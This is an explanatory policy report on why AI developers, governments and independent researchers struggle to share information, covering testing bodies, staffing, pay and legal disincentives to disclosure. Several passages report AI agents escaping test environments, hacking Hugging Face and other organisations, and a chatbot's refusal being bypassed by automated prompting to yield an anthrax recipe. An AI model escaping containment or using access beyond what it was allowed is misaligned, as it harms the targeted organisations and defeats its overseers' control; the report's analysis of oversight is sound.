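# Institutional barriers to productive dialogue between AI developers, governments and researchers

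## Who needs to talk to whom, and what would count as success?

A handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and most of what is known about those models stays inside the companies. Governments have the authority to act on that knowledge, and independent researchers have the skills to check it. The three groups need to exchange what they know to do their jobs, but they often fail to. Many of the obstacles are institutional, meaning that they come from the laws, incentives, budgets and habits of the organisations. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) describes "large insight gaps between industry, governments, academia, and the public" and attributes them to technical complexity, competition, legal issues and safety concerns.

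### The three groups

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build models at or near the highest level of capability. They know how they trained a model, how it behaved in internal tests, what customers do with it, and what their next, unreleased model can do. They want to sell their products, keep their methods from competitors and avoid rules they consider clumsy. Their practical power comes from deciding when to release a model and who sees it first.

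Governments know less about the models but more about the threats. Judging whether a model's advice would help someone build a weapon can require secret knowledge, so the UK government argued that only states can run tests that bear on national security. Governments want safety, economic growth and a lead over rival countries, and these goals sometimes conflict. They can legislate, fine and prosecute, but the office that understands a model may have no power to act on what it finds. Three public bodies deal directly with frontier developers. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation inside a government department. CAISI, in the US Commerce Department, is the US government's centre for testing AI models. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models (those that can do many kinds of task) under the EU's AI Act.

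Independent researchers work in universities, non-profit groups and testing firms. They know how to design a test and how earlier tests went wrong. They want access to models, freedom to publish and the attention of people with power. They can check, publish and criticise, but they can't order anyone to act. Their independence is also a matter of degree, since some of their money comes from developers and governments. The AI Security Institute alone has more than £15 million for research grants.

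### What moves between them

Information can travel in six directions among developers, governments and researchers. For instance, developers send incident reports to governments. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. Both companies voluntarily disclosed documents. The EU AI Office judged the documents insufficient and requested more, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

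Threat intelligence, meaning warnings about who might attack what and how, goes from governments to developers. On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It provides for a clearinghouse in which federal agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would find and confirm software vulnerabilities and distribute the patches. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed to two weaknesses. The Treasury, which leads the work, had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget, and a federal store of sensitive model details and threat data would itself attract attackers.

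Researchers depend on developers for test results. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it was limiting the release of a model called Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit security flaws in software. Most outside researchers could not check this finding because the limited release kept them from testing the model themselves.

Researchers often need more access than an ordinary customer account provides, so they have to ask developers for it. A model with its safeguards on may refuse to help with a cyberattack, and the refusal doesn't show whether it could have helped. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI. A university team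 has to ask for the same access without government backing. The UK government conceded in 2023 that advanced AI development "is too often kept out of reach of academia and civil society".

Governments can show researchers draft rules while there is still time to change them. This mattered for Executive Order 14409. An earlier draft required a 90-day review of new models before release, The Next Web reported, and Trump cancelled a signing ceremony on 21 May over worries that the order could weaken America's competitive edge. The version he signed asks developers to volunteer access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that officials finished the framework for implementing the order in August and that the White House arranged a meeting with industry partners, but the official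 who confirmed this gave no details of the framework's contents. At that point, researchers with views on whether 30 days is long enough to test a model had no published text to comment on.

Researchers report their findings to governments. The largest example is the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Scientists from 30 countries contributed to it, and an interim version came out in May 2024. The report makes no policy recommendations. *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024), from the London think tank Chatham House, praised the report's openness about uncertainty and added that the value of such exchanges depends on whether anyone turns the findings into concrete policy.

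### Information asymmetry and regulatory capture

Information asymmetry means that one party to an exchange knows much more than the other, and the other cannot easily check. In car safety, the regulator can check for itself. The US road safety agency crashes cars into walls, analyses and publishes the data, and sets standards, according to an Associated Press report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The agency doesn't need the carmaker's goodwill because it can buy the car, which is not possible with an unreleased AI model. In 2023, according to the UK government, most evaluations of the most advanced AI systems took place inside the leading companies, and no one outside them, including governments, could verify the results.

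A government in that position can take the company's word or ignore it, and neither is a good basis for policy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues for "verifiable evidence" over "institutional faith". Even a government that intends to regulate strictly needs some dialogue to get such evidence, because officials who don't know what a company measures won't know which documents to demand. Developers also need information from governments, because without access to secret intelligence they may badly misjudge which of their models' abilities matter to an attacker.

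Regulatory capture happens when a public body comes to serve the interests of the industry it oversees. It can happen without bribery, because officials may rely on a company for access to its models, for explanations of how the models work and perhaps for a future job. They can then come to see problems as the company does, and to avoid findings that would end the relationship. Dialogue is therefore risky as well as necessary, because the more a public body depends on talking to companies for information, the more it has to lose by annoying them.

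CAISI's official tasks show how the two can conflict. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's latest name, it evaluates models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also serves as "industry's primary point of contact" in the US government and is supposed to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. An evaluator that also has to defend an industry abroad has a reason to go easy on it at home, though this doesn't prove capture and CAISI doesn't, strictly speaking, oversee anyone. After officials at the centre were asked to report informally to a White House office, ABC News reported in November 2026 that critics feared its findings could be altered or muted in deference to the tech industry. Others thought that closeness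 to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money.

Politics can compromise researchers' independence too. Chatham House warned that policymakers can co-opt or reframe supposedly independent expertise to suit their own agendas, and that some scientists have political biases of their own.

### A working test

Meetings are easy to count, and the count proves little. An exchange between these groups is productive if it meets four conditions:

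- Information moves that would not otherwise have moved.
- The receiver can judge it.
- It can change a decision.
- The parties are willing to continue.

To count as a success, an exchange must provide something new. A private briefing on a document that the company will publish next week adds almost nothing, however cordial. Early access to a model does add something, and by May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that developers had not yet released.

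An office needs both expert staff and detailed evidence to judge the information it receives. A one-page summary of test results, for example, gives even experts little to work with.

Dialogue can succeed without changing a decision, as long as the information could have changed it. A test that finds nothing wrong may rightly leave the release date unchanged, but a bad result must be able to move it, so someone must still have a choice to make when the result arrives. With the British and American testing bodies, that is usually the developer, since UK AISI takes no responsibility for release decisions and NIST describes the product improvements that follow from CAISI's agreements as voluntary. The decision can also be the government's, and public statements can influence it. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reported that Anthropic's announcement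 about Mythos Preview alarmed officials and helped persuade the White House to support some safety measures.

Willingness to continue matters because developers replace their models within months, and a government can learn only so much about the next model from access to the last. A captured agency would meet this condition more easily than the others, since a company has no reason to end a relationship in which it gives up nothing. Good relations therefore count as success only where the other conditions also hold.

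Lobbying, public relations and formal enforcement also convey information, but they differ from dialogue in the sender's aim or freedom to refuse. A lobbyist selects facts to win a particular decision and has little reason to supply contrary ones. Public relations aims at an organisation's reputation, and its audience need not be able to check the claims. Real exchanges can be hard to classify. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after a meeting with Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described a four-point plan built around internal controls and independent audits. By early November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' compliance. The signing alone met none of the four conditions, but the audits could meet all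 of them if they take place and someone outside the companies can read them.

In formal enforcement, a company must answer. Compulsion can produce documents that a conversation would not, but a company facing a fine has good reason to let its lawyers write the reply and to volunteer nothing beyond the question. The EU AI Office uses both dialogue and enforcement. The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its first tool of choice, and it expected to continue or even intensify them once its enforcement powers began. A developer in these dialogues knows that a penalty may follow, which could make it more forthcoming or more guarded. After the agent incidents, the Office moved towards enforcement. By 6 December 2026, the Commission was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies to its requests, and formal investigations could open that month, according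 to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

### How the government bodies came about, and what they can compel

Almost all of these arrangements date from 2023 or later. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made voluntary commitments to President Joe Biden's White House to test their models and share information about risks. Britain had set up a Frontier AI Taskforce that spring with an initial £100 million, and leading companies had pledged to give it priority access to their systems.

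In November 2023 the UK hosted the first global AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. The participating countries agreed to support the scientific report that Bengio later chaired. The British government turned its taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, which it later renamed the AI Security Institute. Ministers hoped the new body could act as a "trusted intermediary". Developers had no clear channel for telling the government what they knew, and competition law and worries about intellectual property limited what they could tell each other.

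The United States founded its own AI Safety Institute at about the same time. Trump returned to office in January 2025 and on his first day rescinded Biden's main executive order on AI. By June the Commerce Department had renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and adjusted its priorities, making it industry's main contact in the government, as SSTI reported. The Congressional Research Service saw a broader shift in US policy from safety, such as making models act on human values, to security, such as protecting them from attack. On 29 September 2026 Trump issued an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). By November CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though this second renaming seems to have changed its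 vocabulary more than its work.

Neither the British nor the American body can force a developer to hand over anything. The UK government said at the outset that its institute "is not a regulator" and would rely on information provided voluntarily. CAISI works through voluntary agreements, and Executive Order 14409 expressly avoids creating any licence or permit for new models. The Congressional Research Service noted that voluntary review could miss dangers if major developers decline to take part, officials define the relevant models too narrowly, or the review is too short. Other parts of the US government can compel developers to act. The Service also noted that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

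The EU AI Office is the exception among the three. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation and require developers to reduce risks. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the Office can commission independent evaluations, which can extend to a model's source code. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the agent incidents are the first serious test of these powers and that lawyers dispute how far the Act applies to them.

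## Why do governments have too few people who understand frontier AI?

The legal power to demand documents is of little use to a government office if nobody there can interpret them. Governments employ many lawyers and policy officials but very few people who have trained a large AI model or tried to make one fail. The best-known reason is low pay, but slow recruitment, security vetting, the low status of technical jobs and unsettled leadership also contribute. Britain's experience suggests that a government can get around many of these obstacles without matching industry pay.

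### Three bodies compared

CAISI is by far the smallest of the three main public bodies. Mahmood's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) put its staff at 20 to 30 full-time employees and called it "chronically underfunded". Mahmood wrote the brief for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration. UK AISI has several times CAISI's funding and is about to get more, since HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised it an additional £120 million in October. In autumn 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* described the office as growing but short of senior experts.

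| | CAISI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | $10 million a year | £66 million a year (about $88 million), before the additional £120 million | €46.5 million (about $55 million), possibly for more than one year |
| Staff | 20–30 (March 2026) | More than 100 technical staff; about 250 people in all in August 2025 | More than 125, with 35 more planned (autumn 2025) |

Even the $10 million isn't guaranteed. Mahmood counted $30 million in total since 2024 but found no regular annual appropriation, so the centre can't be sure of next year's funding when it offers someone a job.

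The American and British bodies have roughly similar budgets per employee. CAISI has $330,000 to $500,000 for each and UK AISI about $350,000, though the staff and budget figures come from slightly different dates. These budgets also have to cover computing, which makes testing expensive. UK AISI has an advantage here because, by its own account, it gets priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of publicly funded computing.

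Whether an agency has enough staff depends on its duties. The Commerce Secretary gave CAISI six broad tasks in June 2025, and the White House's AI Action Plan added 15, some of which overlap. Together, that is nearly one task per employee. The EU AI Office has well over 100 responsibilities, and Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued that its safety and compliance units alone needed at least 200 people. UK AISI has no law to enforce, so its staff can concentrate on studying advanced models.

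### Reading a developer's warning

Suppose a developer tells an official that its new model has completed a simulated attack on a company's network. UK AISI runs a 32-step test of this kind that would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 AISI found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish it much faster. An experienced tester would ask how often the model succeeded, whether anyone gave it hints, whether the simulated network had working defences, and how the previous model did. Depending on the answers, the result could be an emergency or a modest improvement. An official who doesn't know to ask these questions can either raise the alarm every time, until ministers stop listening, or accept the developer's own view of how serious the result is.

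Reassuring results are just as hard to interpret. In one session described by The New York Times, a chatbot refused to tell four UK AISI experts how to make anthrax. They then used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it gave them a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The developer could have truthfully reported that the model refuses such requests, and only someone who knew how to attack a model could have shown how easily the refusal could be bypassed. The institute's staff found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested. They share these results with the companies, which try to fix the problems and report back, an exchange that needs skilled people on both sides.

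Writing rules takes similar knowledge. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher who used to work at DeepMind, told Transformer that setting a threshold for computing power, or specifying what an auditor must be able to inspect, requires people who know how companies train and deploy models. Legislatures may have even fewer of these people than the testing bodies do. The Partnership for Public Service's *How Congress Should Shape AI Implementation in Federal Agencies* (2026) recommends that each relevant congressional committee have at least one staffer or fellow with hands-on AI experience, which suggests that many committees have none.

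### What an engineer would earn

In 2025, US law capped salaries on the General Schedule, the pay scale for most federal employees below executive rank, at $195,200. Agencies can add bonuses, but Mahmood explains that an employee's total pay can't normally exceed $250,600, the top rate for the government's most senior executives. The federal personnel office can make exceptions for a few critical positions.

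Britain has rigid civil service pay bands too, and UK AISI gets around them with an allowance. The Stack reported that an older advertisement for a post leading safeguards analysis offered a base salary of £54,710 plus an allowance of £50,290 to £80,290.

A mid-career machine-learning engineer would be comparing offers roughly like these:

| Employer | Yearly pay |
|---|---|
| US federal agency | At most $195,200, or $250,600 with bonuses |
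| UK AISI | £105,000–£135,000 in the older advertisement (about $141,000–$182,000); at most £145,000 in 2026 (about $195,000), except for senior leaders |
| EU AI Office | $55,000–$120,000, lightly taxed |
| AI company | Median above $500,000 |

At the top of the ordinary federal scale, the engineer would give up about $305,000 a year, or $610,000 over two years. Most engineers would start lower on the scale and lose more. The most sought-after researchers can earn $1 million or more in industry. Congress couldn't fix this for CAISI just by abolishing the pay ceilings, because the centre's $10 million would employ only 20 engineers at the industry median and leave nothing for computers.

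Having to give up shares can deter recruits more than a lower salary. Mahmood notes that people who join the federal government generally have to sell most of their holdings in private technology companies. Ian Hogarth, the investor who chairs UK AISI, sold his Anthropic stake after joining the institute to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and by May 2026 its value was approaching $900 billion. Governments have good reason to insist on such sales, since an official who owns part of a developer could profit from a lenient finding. But people who joined a leading company early and stayed have the most to lose, and they are also the most likely to know what it hasn't published.

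The pay gap also adds to the risk of regulatory capture, because it makes a later job with a developer more tempting.

### Slow hiring and security clearance

Slow hiring also loses candidates who would accept the pay. Recruitment at the EU AI Office took several months in 2025, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with AI risk, told Transformer that applicants took other jobs while they waited. The Office closed applications for a lead scientific adviser, who would evaluate general-purpose models, in December 2024 and still hadn't filled the post the following September. OpenAI alone released GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5 in those nine months. If an office starts recruiting when a worrying model appears, a newer model will probably be out by the time the expert arrives. UK AISI published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced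 it, which was possible only because the testers were already in place.

American hiring rules, originally meant to prevent favouritism, require federal agencies to rank candidates in a rigid way. The federal personnel office has let agencies skip much of this process for AI jobs, but only about 30 percent of AI job announcements used the exemption in the first months after President Biden's October 2023 order, according to the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024).

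Faster hiring doesn't help much if recruiters can't recognise a good candidate. According to the Partnership for Public Service, federal personnel offices often lack the capacity to recruit technical staff and the money to test applicants' skills, and they use a job classification system designed in the 1940s for clerical work. A 2024 law required agencies to assess technical skills rather than rely on candidates' self-assessments. Without a proper test, an agency may hire someone who can talk fluently about AI but can't find the flaw in a developer's experiment.

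Security clearance adds another wait, and its length is uncertain because applicants often can't see where their case stands. Until they are cleared, new evaluators can talk to developers but can't read secret intelligence or tell developers what the government is most worried about.

Nationality rules limit whom governments can hire. US security clearances generally go only to citizens, while Mahmood describes the staff of AI developers as mostly foreign nationals. The European Commission requires its staff to be EU citizens and faces political pressure to balance 27 nationalities. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that the pool of European AI experts is very small and that many of them move to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

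### The standing of technical jobs

Government technology work has long had a reputation as a dull career. In 2018, federal technology specialists over 60 outnumbered those under 30 by four to one. In another survey that Mahmood cites, only 47 percent of workers thought their workplace meaningfully recognised differences in performance. Application figures don't fit well with his view that diversity programmes also put technical experts off. Biden's task force openly prioritised recruiting from a diverse pool, and applications for AI-related federal jobs in early 2024 were double those in similar periods of the previous two years. The Trump administration's Tech Force, which offers one- or two-year postings, then drew more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month.

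Many technical people will consider government work under either party. It is less clear how many of them understand frontier models, because the 2024 count of "AI and AI-enabling" jobs included lawyers, product managers and recruiters. Agencies hired just over 150 people into such jobs in five months, planned to hire 500 more, and said they needed another 350 beyond those.

Low standing also affects staff after they arrive. A technical adviser several grades below the official who meets the developer may see only a summary of the discussion, when it's too late to question the developer. Britain has sometimes avoided this by giving technical people direct access to political leaders. Jade Leung, who led a governance team at OpenAI, served as UK AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser at the same time.

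### CAISI's changing leadership

In April 2026, CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, lost the job within days of getting it. Axios reported that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. A Commerce Department official said Fall's appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to announce a new director within weeks. In the meantime, Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean who had become director of NIST on 30 June, would also serve as CAISI's acting director. In early November, ABC News reported that the centre still had no permanent leader and that other staff had left.

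It was also unclear who directed the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the Commerce Secretary had invited two White House officials to co-manage CAISI around April. By October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials, at least a tenth of its staff, to the White House, where they would report to those two. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions on AI were made.

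Before handing over an unreleased model, a developer wants to know who will see it and whether an official's assurances will hold after that official leaves. CAISI's written agreements with developers, including non-disclosure agreements, should survive a change of director, but personal trust may not. An acting director is also in a weak position to promise how the centre will use what it learns. However, there is little evidence that these problems have caused actual damage.

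UK AISI also changed its leaders in 2026. In May it had an interim director, Adam Beaumont. In September the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced Leung's new role. By the end of November the institute had two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Turnover is therefore probably less of a problem than a long vacancy and a confused chain of command.

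Congress could make CAISI more secure by establishing it in law and authorising its funding. In June 2026 the House science committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would do both, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. It may want competent people in government to talk to, or it may prefer voluntary testing by a well-funded centre to regulation.

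### Why UK AISI recruited better

A Biden administration task force acknowledged in 2024 that the US government "cannot match private sector compensation" for technical roles. The British government can't either, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit UK AISI with bringing top technical talent into government despite its lower salaries. Many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages for what some called a "tour of duty".

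UK AISI's top salary for staff below senior leadership, about $195,000, is almost identical to the ordinary American pay ceiling, so that ceiling can't be the main reason CAISI is so much smaller. The same salary may be more attractive in London than in the United States, where AI companies pay more, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference in size.

Britain's AI Security Institute made the rest of the job more appealing. Its founders freed it from much of the usual civil service procedure, and Hogarth compares it to a start-up. For technical posts, it considers applications as they arrive, sets a coding test and holds two to four interviews, so that experts can judge candidates' skills. Many of these posts are open to nearly all nationalities. Recruits get powerful computers, early access to leading models, a chance to publish, and well-known colleagues such as Geoffrey Irving,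 who came from Google DeepMind. American officials who work on secret networks have much less computing power. In 2025 US Central Command, which runs military operations in the Middle East, obtained 28 advanced Nvidia chips for classified work. Its chief data officer called this a "huge, significant amount", though commercial data centres had tens or hundreds of thousands at the time.

No one has measured how much each of these attractions contributes. CAISI also offers some of them. It tests unreleased models, and most of its staff are engineers and scientists, drawn from places that include frontier developers, universities and start-ups. It seems able to find good people but has the money to employ only a few. Mahmood recommends giving it $50 million to $100 million a year, which would put its budget in the same range as UK AISI's. The EU AI Office had more posts, but it paid less, hired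 more slowly and had fewer eligible candidates. At least two of its staff moved to UK AISI in 2025, although it also attracted one of UK AISI's experts.

Governments can evidently compete for about a hundred specialists, and they don't need to attract the whole profession. It is less certain that they could recruit on a much larger scale. UK AISI still finds recruitment difficult, similar bodies now exist in ten other countries, and people on a tour of duty will eventually leave.

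### Could a small team or outside evaluators be enough?

A government might not need many experts. Mahmood wants a larger CAISI, but he argues that a small group of informed analysts could have foreseen AI's rising demand for electricity years in advance by extending trends that were already visible. CAISI has also completed more than 40 evaluations with a couple of dozen people, although that number doesn't measure how deep the evaluations went.

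A small team can probably decide which of a developer's warnings deserve a closer look. Testing several companies' models at once for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control is harder, because each field needs its own specialists. If the team's only biologist leaves, the government can no longer judge a developer's evidence on biological dangers, and the developer may release its next model before the government can hire a replacement.

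Contractors could fill some of the gaps. They can pay market salaries and hire quickly, and the EU AI Office already has the power to commission independent evaluations. But officials still have to choose a competent contractor, specify the test and notice if the results leave something out. American purchasing staff have had little preparation for these tasks. A federal programme to train them in AI had fewer than 15,000 registrations in 2024, while the Pentagon alone employed 186,000 people in procurement. The contractor may also work for developers and want to keep them as clients.

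## Why do developers hold back what they know from governments?

Even a government office with plenty of experts can interpret only what a developer gives it, and developers have several legal and commercial reasons to give it little. A company that reports a dangerous result to one official can't be sure who else will read the report. The facts that would help a safety tester might also help a prosecutor, a competitor or a shareholder who has lost money. Some of these worries are well founded, but others, such as the fear of public-records requests, are less justified than they seem.

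### Lawsuits and fines

A developer's statements can become evidence against it. US courts generally exclude second-hand statements, but they make an exception for what the opposing party said. Suppose a company writes to an agency that its model sometimes ignores instructions, and the model later causes harm. A victim who obtains the letter can use it to show what the company knew. This matters in a negligence case, where the victim must prove that the company could have foreseen the harm.

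Florida made a similar argument when it sued OpenAI in June 2026. Its Attorney General's Office alleges that the company disregarded repeated warnings from internal and outside experts. A company whose staff never wrote down their concerns would have less to fear from such a suit, but it would also learn less about its own models and have less to tell a government.

After an accident, a company often asks lawyers to direct the internal investigation, because US law keeps many communications between lawyers and clients confidential. Most US appeals courts hold that a company gives up this protection for any document it voluntarily hands to a government agency. Private parties suing the company can then demand the document too. The company may therefore give even an agency it trusts a summary instead of the full investigation report.

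Governments also consist of many separate bodies. CAISI can't fine anyone, but a state attorney general or the European Commission can, and a promise of confidentiality from CAISI doesn't bind either of them.

The law can discourage companies from making precise promises. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they manage severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. A company therefore risks less by promising to "consider" stopping training when a test score reaches a certain level than by promising to stop, because the vaguer promise is almost impossible to break.

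### Public records, trade secrets and leaks

The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone, including a company's competitors, request records from a federal agency, but it exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The Supreme Court made this exemption easier to use in 2019, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. Companies no longer have to prove that releasing the information would cause them substantial competitive harm. Information can now qualify if the company keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Agencies usually have to warn a company before they release its commercial information. Developers still face some risk of disclosure, because an incident report may contain facts that aren't commercial, and each state has its own records law.

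Trade secrets are a stronger reason for caution. US law protects a secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to guard it and it is valuable because others don't know it. Once it becomes public, the protection ends. Competitors would often pay for the details that safety testers most want, such as how a company trained a model and what behaviour it rewarded. Sharing these details under a confidentiality agreement doesn't normally forfeit the protection, and a federal employee who leaks a trade secret can go to prison. But punishing the leaker wouldn't make the method secret again, and even an honest tester might later join a rival company, still knowing what they saw.

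Hackers could also steal the information from the agency. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. If that is right, OpenAI has direct evidence that governments can't always protect their data.

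Developers' own security may not be much better, though. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made commitments to the White House that included protecting their unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published no adequate evidence that they were doing so, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). An agency also doesn't need to store a model to test it, since testers can often connect to the developer's computers.

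### Competitors and investors

Competition law forbids rival companies from fixing prices or agreeing to limit what they sell, and regulators can treat an exchange of sensitive commercial information as a sign of such an agreement. Warning rivals that a new jailbreak (a way of getting around a model's safeguards) works on several companies' models is fairly safe. In 2014 the US competition authorities said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. Agreeing to delay new models until everyone has fixed the problem would be much riskier, because it would restrict what customers can buy.

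Competition law mainly limits what rivals tell each other. It might make a company's lawyers nervous about a government meeting that three competitors also attend, but it's a poor excuse for withholding information from an official in a private meeting.

A company that plans to list its shares on a stock market also has to consider investors. In the United States, it must describe the important risks in a registration document, and people who buy the shares can sue if the document is misleading. For example, a developer might privately tell CAISI that its next model escapes its test environment in one run out of a thousand, but tell investors only that its models "may behave unexpectedly". If an escape later caused the share price to fall, the private report would show that the company knew more than it told investors. Its lawyers would want the two accounts to match, so the company would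 have to tell investors more or the government less. A listing can also encourage openness, because a company that has already described a risk to investors loses little by explaining it to an official.

Finally, a company may suffer for being the first to report a problem. If five companies have the same problem and only one reports it, regulators know of only one company to investigate, and customers may conclude that the other four are safer. OpenAI raised this objection when California sued it, with a spokesperson saying the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

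### A simple disclosure calculation

Suppose a company has discovered something embarrassing about its model and cares only about its own money. It can compare the expected cost of telling the government with the expected cost of silence:

- Cost of telling = (chance of a penalty × size of the penalty) − benefit of telling
- Cost of silence = chance that the fact emerges anyway × cost if it does

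A developer that tells a government about a problem might gain goodwill and expert help with it. If the developer stays silent and is found out, the consequences are usually worse than the ordinary penalty, because the company looks dishonest as well as careless.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a developer gains $10 million by telling the government what it knows. It would lose $100 million if it were penalized after telling, and $150 million if it stayed silent and were exposed. The probabilities of penalty and exposure depend on the situation.

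| Situation (invented numbers) | Chance of a penalty after telling | Expected cost of telling | Chance the fact emerges anyway | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival is silent and no outsider knows | 60% | $50 million | 10% | $15 million | Silence |
| Rival is silent but a victim has noticed | 60% | $50 million | 90% | $135 million | Telling |
| Rival has reported a similar problem | 30% | $20 million | 40% | $60 million | Telling |

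If its rival stays silent, a developer does better to stay silent too, as long as the chance of exposure is below one in three. The chance is probably much lower than that for most failures inside a company's own test environment, because no outsider is there to see them.

In this example, a rival's disclosure lowers the chance of a penalty, because the problem now looks common to the industry and regulators have to divide their attention. It also raises the chance of exposure, because journalists and officials start asking every company the same question. The lower chance of a penalty is debatable, since an alarming report could make regulators tougher on everyone. But even if that chance stayed at 60 percent, telling would cost $50 million, while staying silent would cost $60 million.

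If two companies both face these numbers, each does best by copying the other. Both could stay silent indefinitely, or one company's disclosure could prompt the other to disclose. Silence costs them $15 million each if both stay silent, compared with $20 million each if both disclose. These figures leave out the harm to everyone else, which is the main reason a government would want the information.

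Real companies don't have such exact figures, and some of their staff would report a danger even if doing so hurt the company. Still, the calculation suggests that companies will be most open about what outsiders are likely to discover, which is also what a government least needs to hear from them.

### How much companies share

Wang and colleagues tried to measure whether companies had kept their promises to the White House. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's own public documents up to the end of 2024. Two team members separately scored every company on every indicator, agreed about 76 percent of the time, and settled their disagreements with the rest of the team. Companies scored 53 percent on average, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent.

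One of the eight commitments covered information sharing, and its four indicators produced very different results:

| Indicator | Companies with public evidence |
|---|---|
| Set up or joined a forum for sharing information | 16 of 16 (100%) |
| Shared information with other companies | 9 of 16 (56.3%) |
| Belonged to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 of 16 (43.8%) |
| Shared information with governments | 2 of 16 (12.5%) |

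All 16 companies earned the first point just by joining a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). To earn the last point, a company had to share non-public information with a government, and testimony to Congress didn't count. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned it, because they had signed agreements that let the institute test their models directly. The agreements show only that the two companies agreed to give access, and the study didn't examine how much the institute learned.

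A company with a zero may still have shared information with governments, since the companies hadn't promised to publish details of what they shared and a confidential briefing would leave no public trace. CAISI has also signed more agreements since 2024. Still, competition law doesn't easily explain the result, because more companies showed evidence of sharing with rivals than with governments. That comparison is rough, since the researchers set a strict standard for sharing with governments.

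Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. These totals cover risk management in general, so they don't measure how willing a company is to inform a government. They also reflect written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has committed to.

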